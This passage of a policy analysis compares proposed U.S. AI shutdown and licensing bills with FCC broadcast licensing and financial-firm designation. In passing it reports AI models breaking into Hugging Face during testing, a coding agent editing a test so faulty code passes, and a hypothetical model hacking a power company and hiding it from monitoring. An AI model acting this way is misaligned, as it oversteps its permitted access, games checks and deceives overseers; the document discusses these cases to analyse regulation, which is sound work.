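The June export-control letter is a closer case. Sacks had defended it by pointing to cyber weapons, and the bill lists help with those among its dangers. Anthropic could have argued that this was the real reason for the letter, since the clause applies whenever catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the reason. Commerce would have answered that its letter concerned foreign military intelligence and never mentioned 50 deaths or $1 billion. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, supports a narrow reading because it describes the clause as covering restrictions "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". Commerce would probably have won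 on the wording of its letter, but Anthropic could at least have put the question to a judge, despite the export law's bar on most court review.

The clause gives officials a reason to describe a model as less dangerous. If they call it catastrophically dangerous, they have to make findings, hold a hearing and accept an expiry date, but if they call it a moderate security risk, they can keep using an export-control letter without those limits. The clause also protects only models above 10^26 operations, so it would not have covered many of Anthropic's. Nor would it cover an improper request like the one OpenAI accepted in June, because nobody needed to enforce it.

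Widening the clause to cover any restriction based on a model's capabilities would close most of these gaps. It would also block ordinary export controls on sending a model's weights to a hostile country, unless the drafters wrote an exception, which an official could then try to use. A simpler safeguard might be to require Commerce to publish its reasons within 30 days whenever it restricts a named frontier model, on any ground.

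### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act with support from both parties. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the bill's sponsors cited the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The bill would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown, acting through the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA.

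The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies with at least $500 million in revenue from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at cloud prices "as determined by the Secretary". The Secretary's choice of price can therefore determine whether a company is covered. A system that took 40 million chip-hours would fall below the computing threshold at $2 an hour ($80 million) and above it at $3 ($120 million).

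These thresholds might soon change, because the secretary would have to update by rule the definitions of who and what is covered within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. The secretary would consider the burden on small businesses, national security, the system's capabilities and "such other factors as the Secretary determines relevant". Yearly updates could lower the compute threshold as compute needs fall, which the FRONTIER Act does not allow. But the catch-all factor gives a court very little basis for reviewing a new definition, and a secretary who knew every developer's revenue could set a threshold that covers one developer and exempts another.

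The secretary could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident" has occurred, not because he predicts one. But the definition is broad enough to include any case, outside structured testing, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent that edits a test so that its faulty program will pass has arguably done that. If all the leading models sometimes misbehave in this way, the secretary could find an incident at whichever company he chose. His order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so a court might well reject a full shutdown over an edited test, but he could still impose a smaller restriction on Alder and none on Birch.

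The definition may also exclude the incidents its sponsors had in mind. OpenAI's models were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face, and the bill excludes incidents during testing. The secretary would face the same dispute over escaped tests as the European Commission, though the bill's phrase "in a controlled environment" would help him. The Fable bypass probably would not have counted either, because people got around the safeguards and the model did not act on its own.

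The bill does not require the secretary to notify the company before issuing an order or to give it a written finding, although he must report his determination to Congress. The company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the order stays in force while the petition is pending. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the petition fails. An order has no expiry date and lasts until the secretary lifts it or a court sets it aside. The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $20 million a day.

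Treating silence as denial prevents the secretary from stalling the company by never answering. But it also lets him reject the company's best arguments without reading them or giving reasons that a court could examine. The bill does let the company go to the D.C. Circuit from the first day, which is quicker than under the FRONTIER Act. But because the bill has no exclusive-means clause, a developer that won in court could still receive an export-control letter the next day.

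### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating a bill of its own. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend a model. The judge could do so only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its creator's control posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. No other department or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Evaluators from a Commerce registry would assess the laboratories and report an imminent threat within 72 hours. The laboratories could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result.

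This is the best protection available to an honest developer with an enemy in the government. The judge does not work for the secretary, sees evidence before the order takes effect, and can ask why Commerce has not brought a similar case against Birch. The procedure also resembles what *Freedman* required of film censors. The bar on other agencies, as reported, applies whatever reason the official gives, so the June letter would have been harder to reconcile with it than with the FRONTIER Act's clause.

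Safety advocates objected that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Evaluators would not need a license, and the government could not compel companies to act until it could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, so a model that might well help someone make a weapon next year would stay on sale. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and would be rewritten. A month earlier, in a coalition letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups had demanded at a minimum that the government, not the companies, set binding standards, that independent audits be mandatory, and that states be free to go further than Congress.

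Anthropic has an interest in these policies. It wrote rules for itself, set a high bar for government action, and had lost access to its own best models for 18 days under a power the draft would abolish. Its spokesperson called the policies sensible and in line with the company's published framework, and they may be sensible despite that interest. As the company that has suffered most from official discretion, Anthropic has probably noticed where it does harm, but probably also undervalues an official's power to act on incomplete evidence. The court requirement seems worth keeping, with a lower standard of proof for a short first order.

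### The Senate draft and Amodei's November proposal

Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill but have not published its text. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that it would make companies responsible for designing safe products. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that companies would owe a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks and that the government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe. A company whose model was blocked could then go to federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

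Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a judge before a model is shut off, while under the Senate version, as reported, the model is shut off first and the company then has to persuade a judge. An official also decides whether a company has taken "reasonable steps," and he could ask Alder for proof every month and never ask Birch. A published list of what counts as proof and a fixed timetable for requesting it would prevent much of this unequal treatment. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

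Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes further than his company's draft. It proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. It also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one, but it opposes a general pause. According to Axios, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the biggest companies would write rules to suit themselves.

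A fixed wait leaves officials less discretion than an approval requirement would, because it ends automatically. Someone must still decide which models are "much stronger", and that decision could give a competitor up to three months of research time. A company that measured its own models would be tempted to rate the latest one only somewhat stronger. If officials wrongly used the power to block training, customers would not notice the missing model, so the developer would have fewer allies than Anthropic had in June, when users all over the world lost Fable at once.

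### One shutdown order, day by day

Suppose Alder's model, while working for a customer, breaks into a power company's network on its own and hides what it did from Alder's monitoring. Nobody is hurt. The model is large enough for every bill to cover it. The government acts on day 0 without warning, Alder uses every remedy at once, and officials take all the time the law allows. For Anthropic's draft, the table assumes that on day 2 a judge grants a temporary order without hearing the other side, which the ordinary federal rules allow for up to 14 days.

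| Day | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model off, with written basis | Model off | Commerce asks the judge, model stays on | Letter arrives, both models off |
| 1–3 | Alder requests a hearing and rescission, Congress gets the order | Alder petitions the secretary and can sue | Judge halts the model on day 2 | Models off |
| 7 | Model off | Petition denied, perhaps by silence | Model off | Models off |
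| 14–16 | Answer due on rescission (day 15) | Model off | Temporary order ends on day 16 unless the judge extends or replaces it | Mythos partly back (day 14) |
| 18 | Model off, no ordinary court review | Model off, case may be before the D.C. Circuit | Depends on the judge | Commerce lifts the requirement |
| 31–38 | Hearing decision by day 31, then a final order or lapse by day 38 | Model off | Depends on the judge | Models on sale |
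| Later | Court review of a final order, which ends by day 128 unless renewed | No end date | Depends on the judge | Commerce may reimpose controls |

Anthropic had its models back on day 18, when Alder could still be waiting under either House bill. This comparison makes the June process look slightly better than it was, because Commerce could have kept its restrictions in place for a year. Anthropic got them lifted by bargaining, which Alder could also try. Under the FRONTIER Act, Alder would have the government's written conditions when it bargained. Under the Kill Switch Act it would have to bargain without them, and the D.C. Circuit might not help quickly, since that court took six and a half months to decide Anthropic's case and left the Pentagon's exclusion in force during that time.

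The FRONTIER Act is slow mainly because the secretary has 30 days to decide the hearing. If he had 10 days, and a judge could suspend a provisional order that lacked adequate evidence, Alder would get a decision by day 11. The secretary would need a case ready almost immediately, but he is supposed to have had reasons for the order on day 0.

Under Anthropic's draft, the model could keep running for two days after an attack on a power company. Most developers would switch it off themselves. If one refused, a rule letting the secretary stop the model for 72 hours while he goes to court would deal with that case without giving him much power to abuse.

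### Where the bills stand

No federal law of this kind had passed by early December 2026. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

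The Senate talks had stalled by the end of that month. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. In October the top Democrat on his committee published her own framework, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Anthropic's draft and Amodei's proposal are not bills before Congress, and either would need a member to introduce it.

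Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, dies, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so Democratic chairs will decide which of these bills get hearings. Trump can still veto any that pass.

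## Broadcast licensing in the United States

U.S. law does not require developers to get a license before releasing an AI model to the public, but every television station needs one to broadcast. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues those licenses and almost never revokes one. Even so, in 2025 it obtained promises about programming from a company that needed its approval for a merger, and in 2026 ABC kept political candidates off a popular talk show for most of the election year.

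### The public interest standard

A broadcaster gets free, exclusive use of part of the public airwaves. In return, the Communications Act of 1934 allows the FCC to grant a license only if doing so serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", a phrase Congress did not define. The FCC's *Defendants’ Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026), filed in its lawsuit with ABC, lists some of the duties the agency has read into the phrase. Stations may not discriminate in hiring, distort the news or broadcast hoaxes, and they must offer rival candidates equal opportunities for airtime. The Act also denies the FCC any "power of censorship".

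A license normally lasts eight years. The FCC must renew it if the station served the public interest, committed no serious violations and showed no pattern of lesser ones. If the FCC cannot make those findings, it has to hold a hearing, and the station stays on the air until the hearing and any court appeal are over.

The FCC must also approve the sale of a station. A buyer has no comparable right to approval, because the FCC must find that the sale serves the public interest. The law sets no deadline for the decision.

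### Leverage through delay

The FCC can defeat a merger by ordering a hearing, because the financing usually expires before the hearing ends. Tribune Media gave up its merger with Sinclair in 2018 after a Republican-led commission ordered a hearing. In 2023, under a Democratic chairwoman, FCC staff ordered one on the investment firm Standard General's purchase of Tegna, a chain of local stations. They said the deal might raise prices for cable customers and cut newsroom jobs. Both are ordinary public interest concerns, but the FCC never had to prove either, because the deal collapsed three months later.

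Delay also hurts companies that are not selling anything. ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes a radio case that the FCC left undecided for nearly six years, until one of the people involved died and the case became moot.

Companies have trouble challenging delay because FCC staff make many of the decisions. A company has to ask the full commission to review a staff order before it can appeal to a court, and the commission has no deadline for answering. When Nexstar, the country's largest owner of local stations, bought Tegna in 2026, staff approved the deal on March 19. Commissioner Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, complained in a statement on the FCC website that the clearance, approval and closing had all happened on the same day. Opponents asked the commission to review the approval and then asked the D.C. Circuit (2026) to make it answer. The court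 refused in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *D.C. Circuit Tosses Challenges to FCC Approval of the Nexstar-TEGNA Merger*. A federal judge in California had already limited the harm from the approval by ordering Nexstar, in a different lawsuit, to run the Tegna stations separately.

### The reopened complaints

In January 2025 the FCC had four pending complaints about political coverage. The Center for American Rights, a conservative legal group, had filed three of them, about ABC's moderation of a presidential debate, CBS's *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris, and Harris's appearance on NBC's *Saturday Night Live*. In the fourth, the Media and Democracy Project, an advocacy group, opposed renewing the license of a Fox station in Philadelphia because Fox News had spread false claims about the 2020 election.

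On January 16, four days before President Trump took office, FCC staff rejected all four filings. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner, became chairman on January 20. Two days later, staff reopened the complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC, but not the case involving Fox.

ABC calls this evidence of favoritism. The FCC replies that the Fox case had a full record after 18 months and concerned programs on a cable network, which needs no license. Nobody had shown that the Philadelphia station aired them. The other three complaints were only months old and concerned licensed stations. The distinction is reasonable, but it does not explain why the complaint against ABC was still open 19 months later if the purpose was to gather more evidence.

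The Fox case is an example of delay under the other party. The petition arrived in July 2023, and a Democratic-led FCC took 18 months to reject a challenge that, by its own account, lacked evidence against the station. There is no sign that officials were punishing Fox, but a Fox station spent those months with an unresolved renewal because of what a sister company had broadcast. The case isn't over, since an advocacy group has asked the D.C. Circuit to make the full commission review the staff's decision, and the court has ordered the FCC to respond, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case*.

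### Paramount and Skydance

The reopened complaint mattered most to CBS because its parent company, Paramount, needed the FCC's approval for its $8 billion merger with Skydance, a film company. Trump had also personally sued CBS over the Harris interview. Many lawyers thought his suit was weak, but Paramount settled it for $16 million in early July 2025. On July 24 the FCC approved the merger 2–1, with Gomez dissenting.

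Skydance had first promised to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias at CBS, to offer a range of political viewpoints, and to have no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. Carr said the lawsuit had nothing to do with the merger review.

The FCC would have had great difficulty making a rule that all networks have an ombudsman for bias, because it is barred from censorship. It avoided that problem by accepting a promise from one applicant, Skydance, which had no reason to challenge a condition it had offered itself. The condition applies to CBS but not to NBC or Fox. Commerce obtained its commitments from Anthropic in June 2026 in much the same way.

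### Pressure on ABC

In March 2025 Carr opened an investigation into the diversity practices of Disney, which owns ABC. ABC says it has since answered more than 600 requests and produced over 13,000 pages in that investigation and a second one.

That September, the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel criticized how Trump and his supporters had reacted to the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," Carr said on a podcast, adding that companies could act on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC". Within hours Nexstar, which owned ABC affiliates and wanted approval to buy Tegna, dropped the show, and ABC suspended it. Nexstar said it had acted on its own. ABC lifted the suspension five days later.

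The second investigation began in February 2026, after James Talarico, a Texas candidate for the U.S. Senate, appeared on ABC's talk show *The View*. FCC staff had ruled in 2002 that the show was exempt from the equal opportunities rule. By July the FCC was asking for staff messages about candidates and a dated list of employees' political donations over four years. When ABC sued in August, no candidate had appeared on the show since Talarico. Carr had meanwhile said he saw no need to enforce the rule against talk radio, where conservative hosts dominate.

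On April 27, Trump demanded that Disney fire Kimmel over a joke about the first lady. The next day, FCC staff ordered the eight stations ABC owns to apply for license renewal within 30 days, although their licenses had between 2.5 and 5.2 years left. A rule allows such an order when it is "essential" to an investigation. The FCC had not used the rule for more than half a century until the day before the ABC order, when it sent one to a smaller company, Bridge News.

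ABC argued that it could not benefit from the early review because, as it reads the Communications Act, the FCC can grant a renewal only in the last 30 days of a license but can deny one at any time. If that reading is right, the best outcome for ABC was to receive the first of its renewals in late 2028. In its brief, the FCC says it would grant the applications if the stations met the criteria, but does not say when.

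In the meantime, anything ABC broadcast could count against it. On July 16 ABC chose not to carry a speech by Trump on its broadcast network, and during the speech he called for ABC to lose its licenses. Carr then said the FCC was looking into the decision. ABC says it streamed the speech online only because it feared retaliation. The FCC replied that ABC had apparently done the same with a speech by President Biden in 2022, which weakens that example.

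### Carr's justification and the reply to it

Carr argues that broadcasters accepted public duties in exchange for free airwaves, and that earlier chairmen stopped enforcing those duties. The FCC says that the early renewals had nothing to do with Kimmel. It says that Disney gave an inadequate answer to the diversity investigation on April 21, and that a renewal proceeding allows public comment and an evidentiary hearing, which an investigation does not. Carr had talked in March, before the joke, about speeding up license reviews. He has also said that the FCC "should not operate as a speech police" and had reached no decision about ABC.

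Some of this is persuasive, since the diversity investigation did start before the disputes over Kimmel and *The View*, and racial discrimination in hiring is a proper ground for refusing a license. The timing of the April order is harder to defend, because FCC staff did not tell Disney in writing what was wrong with its answers until May 15, which was 17 days after they had declared early renewal essential.

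TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, argues that the FCC had better tools. It could bring an ordinary enforcement action if it had evidence of discrimination, or propose a rule if it wanted to redefine the public interest. Broadcasters could challenge either in court. A bipartisan group of former FCC officials called the proceeding "an assault on free speech disguised as regulatory process". In 2017, Carr's Republican predecessor, Ajit Pai, said the FCC could not revoke a license over the content of a particular newscast.

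### The November injunction

ABC sued on August 18, and two days later Judge Loren AliKhan refused to hold an urgent hearing (Broadband Breakfast, *Biden Judge Hands Round 1 to FCC Chairman Brendan Carr*). On November 25, she blocked the FCC's early review of ABC's licenses. "This is not a close case," she wrote (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*).

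Judge AliKhan found that Trump had called eleven times in two years for ABC to lose its licenses and that Carr had treated Trump's rhetoric as "his marching orders", according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). The FCC argued that a company as rich as Disney would not be frightened into silence, but she held that the possible loss of its licenses was enough to chill an ordinary broadcaster. The injunction is preliminary, so ABC has shown only that it will probably win.

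The ruling came 99 days after ABC sued and 211 days after the renewal order. It also came three weeks after the midterm elections. ABC had put Kimmel's interview with Talarico on YouTube instead of television, and no injunction can return that airtime. (Talarico won anyway.)

### Freedman, Lakewood and Vullo

Outside broadcasting, the Supreme Court has been strict about licenses to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore theater owner showed a film without submitting it to the state censors. The censors conceded that they would have approved it, but the Court threw out his conviction because the censorship procedure was defective. The Constitution requires censors to decide quickly and prove their case in court, and it requires the judge to make a prompt final ruling. In an earlier Maryland case, a distributor had needed six months to win on appeal.

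*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) concerned the standards for granting permits. An Ohio city required a yearly permit for newspaper racks on sidewalks and let the mayor refuse one if he gave a reason. The Court struck this down, noting that he could satisfy the ordinance just by saying a permit was "not in the public interest". Newspapers could challenge the ordinance without first being refused a permit, because a publisher that needs the mayor's permission every year may tone down its criticism of him, which would be hard to prove.

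The FCC's "public interest" standard uses the same words that the Court found inadequate in *Lakewood*. It survives because the Court treats broadcasting differently. Two stations on one frequency interfere with each other, so the government has to choose between applicants. The Court upheld the standard on that basis in 1943 and relied on the scarcity of frequencies again in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). *Freedman* and *Lakewood* were therefore little help to ABC, whose case depended on proving retaliation.

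*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerns threats that never become formal orders. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's top insurance regulator, had offered to overlook violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that an official may not coerce a private party in order to suppress someone else's speech. To identify coercion, judges consider the official's power, the wording of the message, any mention of consequences and how the recipient understood it. Carr's remarks about Kimmel closely fit this description of coercion.

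### When the company gives in

*Vullo* gives a company a defense, but the company must choose to use it. Skydance had no reason to sue because it already had its merger. In December 2024, Disney paid $16 million, including legal fees, to settle Trump's suit over an ABC News report, though many outside lawyers thought Disney would have won in court. It fought the FCC only after a new chief executive took over in March 2026.

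A company that gives in also tends to weaken its own evidence that the government pressured it. When Disney announced Kimmel's return, it said it had suspended the show because it felt some of his comments were "ill-timed and thus insensitive". The FCC later quoted that statement in court as proof that Disney had made the decision itself.

In principle the person who loses airtime can sue, as the NRA did. But in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by social media users who said officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts, because the users could not trace particular removals to particular officials. A host whose network cites low ratings would have the same difficulty. Officials also face little personal risk. On remand in the NRA's case, an appeals court held Vullo immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

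### Which safeguards held

The most useful safeguard was the rule that a license stays in force while the FCC reviews it. ABC's stations never went off the air, so its owner, Disney, was able to fight. Paramount needed FCC approval to close its deal, and it settled. Two companies are not much evidence, and the change of leadership at Disney may have mattered as much, but their bargaining positions clearly differed.

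The court remedy eventually worked, though by an unusual route. Congress sends appeals from FCC orders to the appeals courts, which normally wait for a final decision, and the FCC had not made one when it pressured ABC. AliKhan let ABC bring its claim in a trial court anyway. TechFreedom's *The FCC's Jawboning Campaign Against ABC Violates the First Amendment* supports this with *Axon v. FTC* (2023), which allowed an immediate suit over a harm that a later appeal could not repair. The FCC has a serious counterargument that *Axon* covered challenges to an agency's structure, not to how it used a lawful power, and this could decide the case if the FCC appeals.

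The FCC's multi-member structure constrained its chairman less than its designers might have hoped. One party may hold at most three of the five seats, but only Carr, Gomez and a second Republican were in office. Staff under the chairman issued the renewal order and the Nexstar approval without a commission vote. Carr also told a Senate hearing in December 2025 that the FCC was not an independent agency. Gomez could not outvote him, but she published her objections and urged broadcasters to fight, and ABC quoted her throughout its complaint.

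Fixed license terms failed to constrain the FCC because the rule on early renewal had an exception that the agency could trigger by calling its own investigation essential. The renewal standard was never tested. It would probably protect ABC's stations if the FCC ever reached a decision, but the review itself created the pressure.

### Would an AI release license be a license to speak?

If the First Amendment applied, an AI licensing law would need clear standards under *Lakewood* and perhaps the fast procedures of *Freedman*. The exception for broadcast spectrum would not help the government, because one developer's model does not interfere with another's.

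The case for treating model approval as a license to speak is that models mostly produce text, and developers make many choices about what a model will say on contested subjects. An official who can block a release can object to those choices. A developer that needs approval for each new model is also in much the same position as the newspapers in *Lakewood*, which needed the mayor's permission every year.

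The opposing argument is that a license would control what a model can do, and that model weights work more like machine instructions than messages to people. Mark and Scher think weights are probably unprotected. *Lakewood* distinguished licenses aimed at expression from general laws such as building permits, which are poorly suited to censorship. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

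Whether licensing AI models amounts to censorship probably depends on what the licensor may consider. A law that lets officials consider only whether a model can help make a pathogen or break into a power grid resembles a building permit requirement. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system needs adequate standards but not the *Freedman* procedures. A law that lets officials decide whether a release is in the public interest would allow them to consider a model's political slant, as the FCC considered ABC's programming, and would look much more like censorship.

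Alder's chief executive has a right to criticize the government whether or not Alder's model is speech, so a claim of retaliation would not depend on any of this. But Alder would be asking for permission to release a new model, so its position would be closer to Paramount's than to ABC's. It would have nothing to sell while it argued its case unless the law let its earlier models stay on the market.

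## Designating financial firms as systemically important

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that could vote to designate a company, which placed it under the supervision of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. This power covered companies like MetLife, which had become the largest life insurer in the United States without needing a federal license. The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014. By October 2018 none of the four was still designated, and the council has not designated another financial company since.

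### An asset line for banks, a vote for everybody else

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 used two designs. Under one, a company that owned a bank and had at least $50 billion in assets automatically came under stricter rules, which required it to hold more capital and liquid assets and to plan for its own orderly failure. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion for most purposes, but let the Fed apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion.

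Financial companies that did not own banks, such as insurers and lenders, came under the stricter rules only if the council designated them. People call a designated company a "systemically important financial institution", though the act does not use the term. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) calls this arrangement a compromise. Congress wanted to reach such firms because the troubles of Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG had deepened the crisis. But the same asset size means different things in different industries. A life insurer with $300 billion in assets mostly owes money decades from now, while a lender of the same size may have to repay its creditors next week.

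Like any fixed cutoff, the asset threshold for banks could miss risky firms below it. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets shortly before it collapsed in March 2023, below the new $250 billion threshold. Its chief executive had urged Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold to that level. But the threshold was not solely to blame, because the Fed could have applied the full rules to a bank of that size and had instead exempted such banks from several of them in 2019.

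### How the council designates a company

The council has ten voting members. The treasury secretary chairs it, and the others are the heads of eight federal financial regulators and an insurance expert whom the president appoints. When the council considered MetLife, the procedure worked like this:

1. *Eligibility.* At least 85 percent of the company's revenue or assets had to come from financial activities.
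2. *Stage 1.* The council compared a broad group of companies on six numerical measures, such as total assets, total debt and reliance on short-term borrowing.
3. *Stage 2.* It studied the companies that stood out, using mainly public data and information from their regulators. It did not tell the companies.
4. *Stage 3.* It notified the remaining companies, which could submit evidence.
5. *Proposal and hearing.* If the council proposed a designation, the company could ask for a hearing.
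6. *Final vote.* Designation took two-thirds of the members then serving, including the treasury secretary, and the council had to give the company its reasons.
7. *Court review.* The company had 30 days to sue. A federal district judge could rescind the designation only if it was arbitrary and capricious.
8. *Reconsideration.* At least once a year, the council had to ask whether the company still met the criteria. Releasing it took the same two-thirds vote, again including the secretary.

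The law lists ten factors for the council to weigh, including debt, links to other large firms and existing regulation, and lets it add any other risk-related factor it considers appropriate. The law does not rank these factors, just as the EU's AI Act does not rank its seven criteria.

Under the voting rule, a treasury secretary with a grudge against a company needs six allies on a full council to designate it. But the secretary can veto any designation, so a friendly secretary can protect a company alone. Releasing a company also requires the secretary's vote, so a hostile secretary can keep it under supervision even after it has changed.

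The rule protects companies best when different presidents chose the members. According to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), nine voting seats were represented at the council's July 2026 meeting, and President Trump had chosen the head of every agency among them. A majority of regulators might still resist an unreasonable treasury secretary but would have less reason to resist the president.

### MetLife v. FSOC

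The council told MetLife in July 2013 that the company had reached Stage 3. Over the next 14 months, staff met MetLife's representatives 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from the company. In December 2014 the council voted 9–1 to designate MetLife and gave it about 300 pages of reasons. The council's insurance expert cast the dissenting vote.

The council argued that if MetLife got into trouble, which it did not claim had happened, the damage could spread in two ways. Other financial firms that had lent to it or traded with it could suffer large losses. MetLife might also have to sell assets quickly, which would push down prices and hurt others holding similar assets. The council added that existing regulators could not prevent this, and that MetLife's complexity would make it hard to wind up.

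MetLife sued in January 2015, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. She first rejected MetLife's argument that it was ineligible. MetLife said its foreign business, which held more than 30 percent of its assets, did not count as financial activity under the law, so the company failed the 85 percent test. But in 2000 MetLife had itself told the Fed that the vast majority of its subsidiaries were in financial businesses.

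MetLife won because the council had departed from its own published guidance without admitting it. The 2012 guidance sorted the statutory factors into six categories. Size, links to other firms and the difficulty of replacing a company's services were for judging how far its distress might spread. Debt, reliance on short-term funding and weak regulation were for judging how vulnerable it was to distress. In MetLife's case the council assumed that the company was in distress and examined only what would follow. Judge Collyer accepted that an agency may change its interpretation if it explains why, but the council insisted that it had not done so.

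The guidance had also defined a threat to financial stability as one severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". Collyer found that the council had abandoned this definition too. It had added up what other firms stood to lose on paper without estimating their actual losses or showing that those losses would damage the economy.

Her other ground was cost. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court had held that a regulator acted unreasonably when it ignored cost in deciding whether a rule was "appropriate". The council had counted the benefits of supervising MetLife and refused to consider what supervision would cost the company. (It would have struggled to estimate this, because the Fed had not yet written any of the rules that designated insurers would have to follow.)

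The court's ruling on cost is open to question, because Dodd-Frank requires the council to consider "risk-related" factors and never mentions cost. The council also had a reasonable argument on vulnerability, since the statute concerns what a company's distress *could* do, and few people foresaw AIG's distress before 2008. Even the council's latest proposal, which is friendlier to companies, describes such failures as unpredictable and would not require the council to find that distress is reasonably likely. The court's finding that the council had dropped its own definitions without saying so is harder to fault.

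MetLife's win is encouraging for developers worried about selective enforcement, because the judge only had to compare what the council had promised to do with what it did. MetLife did not have to find a similar insurer that the council had spared, or prove that anyone was hostile to it. Anthropic could not have brought such a case over the June export-control letter, because Commerce had published no method for restricting models and Congress has exempted export controls from this kind of review.

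The Obama administration appealed, but the first Trump administration dropped the appeal in 2018, so no higher court has decided whether the council must weigh costs. The case also ended without any finding that MetLife had become safer.

### Two ways out

GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, never sued over its designation. The council designated it in July 2013, and it then got rid of $272 billion of assets, cut its short-term funding by 86 percent and reorganized. The council removed the designation in June 2016. General Electric also had commercial reasons to shrink its lending business, so nobody can say how much of this the designation caused. But GE Capital had removed much of what had made it dangerous, and anybody could check the main figures.

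The council removed the designation of Prudential, another insurer, in October 2018, when the company had more assets than it did when the council designated it. The council published a 66-page explanation, but according to the Congressional Research Service, much of the evidence was blacked out or weighed against the removal. The most obvious change between the two votes was the council's membership. The new members may honestly have thought that the original decision was wrong, and a bigger insurer is not necessarily a riskier one.

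The requirement to give reasons protected MetLife against a mistaken designation but did little to help the public judge Prudential's release. Dodd-Frank lets a designated company sue but gives no similar right to anyone who thinks the council has released a dangerous company.

### One statute, four versions of the criteria

Congress has not changed the criteria for designation since 2010, but the council has rewritten its guidance on applying them each time the party in power has changed since 2017.

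| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Obama | Trump | Biden | Trump |
| Damage that counts as a threat | "significant" damage to the economy | "severe" damage | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | "severe" damage |
| Must try regulating risky activities first? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must weigh costs and benefits? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
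| Must assess how likely distress is? | Yes, on Collyer's reading | Yes | No | Yes |

The Financial Stability Oversight Council's 2019 guidance made designation a last resort, to be used only after trying to regulate activities, which means asking existing regulators to restrict a risky practice at every company that engages in it. The guidance also promised to explain to each designated company how it could have the designation removed. The 2023 guidance removed what the Biden-era council called "unwarranted hurdles" to designation.

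In the Federal Register (2026), the council proposed restoring most of the 2019 version. Before any designation, it would also identify steps that a company or its regulators could take, and it generally expects them to address the risk within 180 days. The law firm Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) concludes that the proposal would "lengthen and narrow" the path to designation. In July the council was still working on the final text, and Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions no vote on it at the September 29 meeting.

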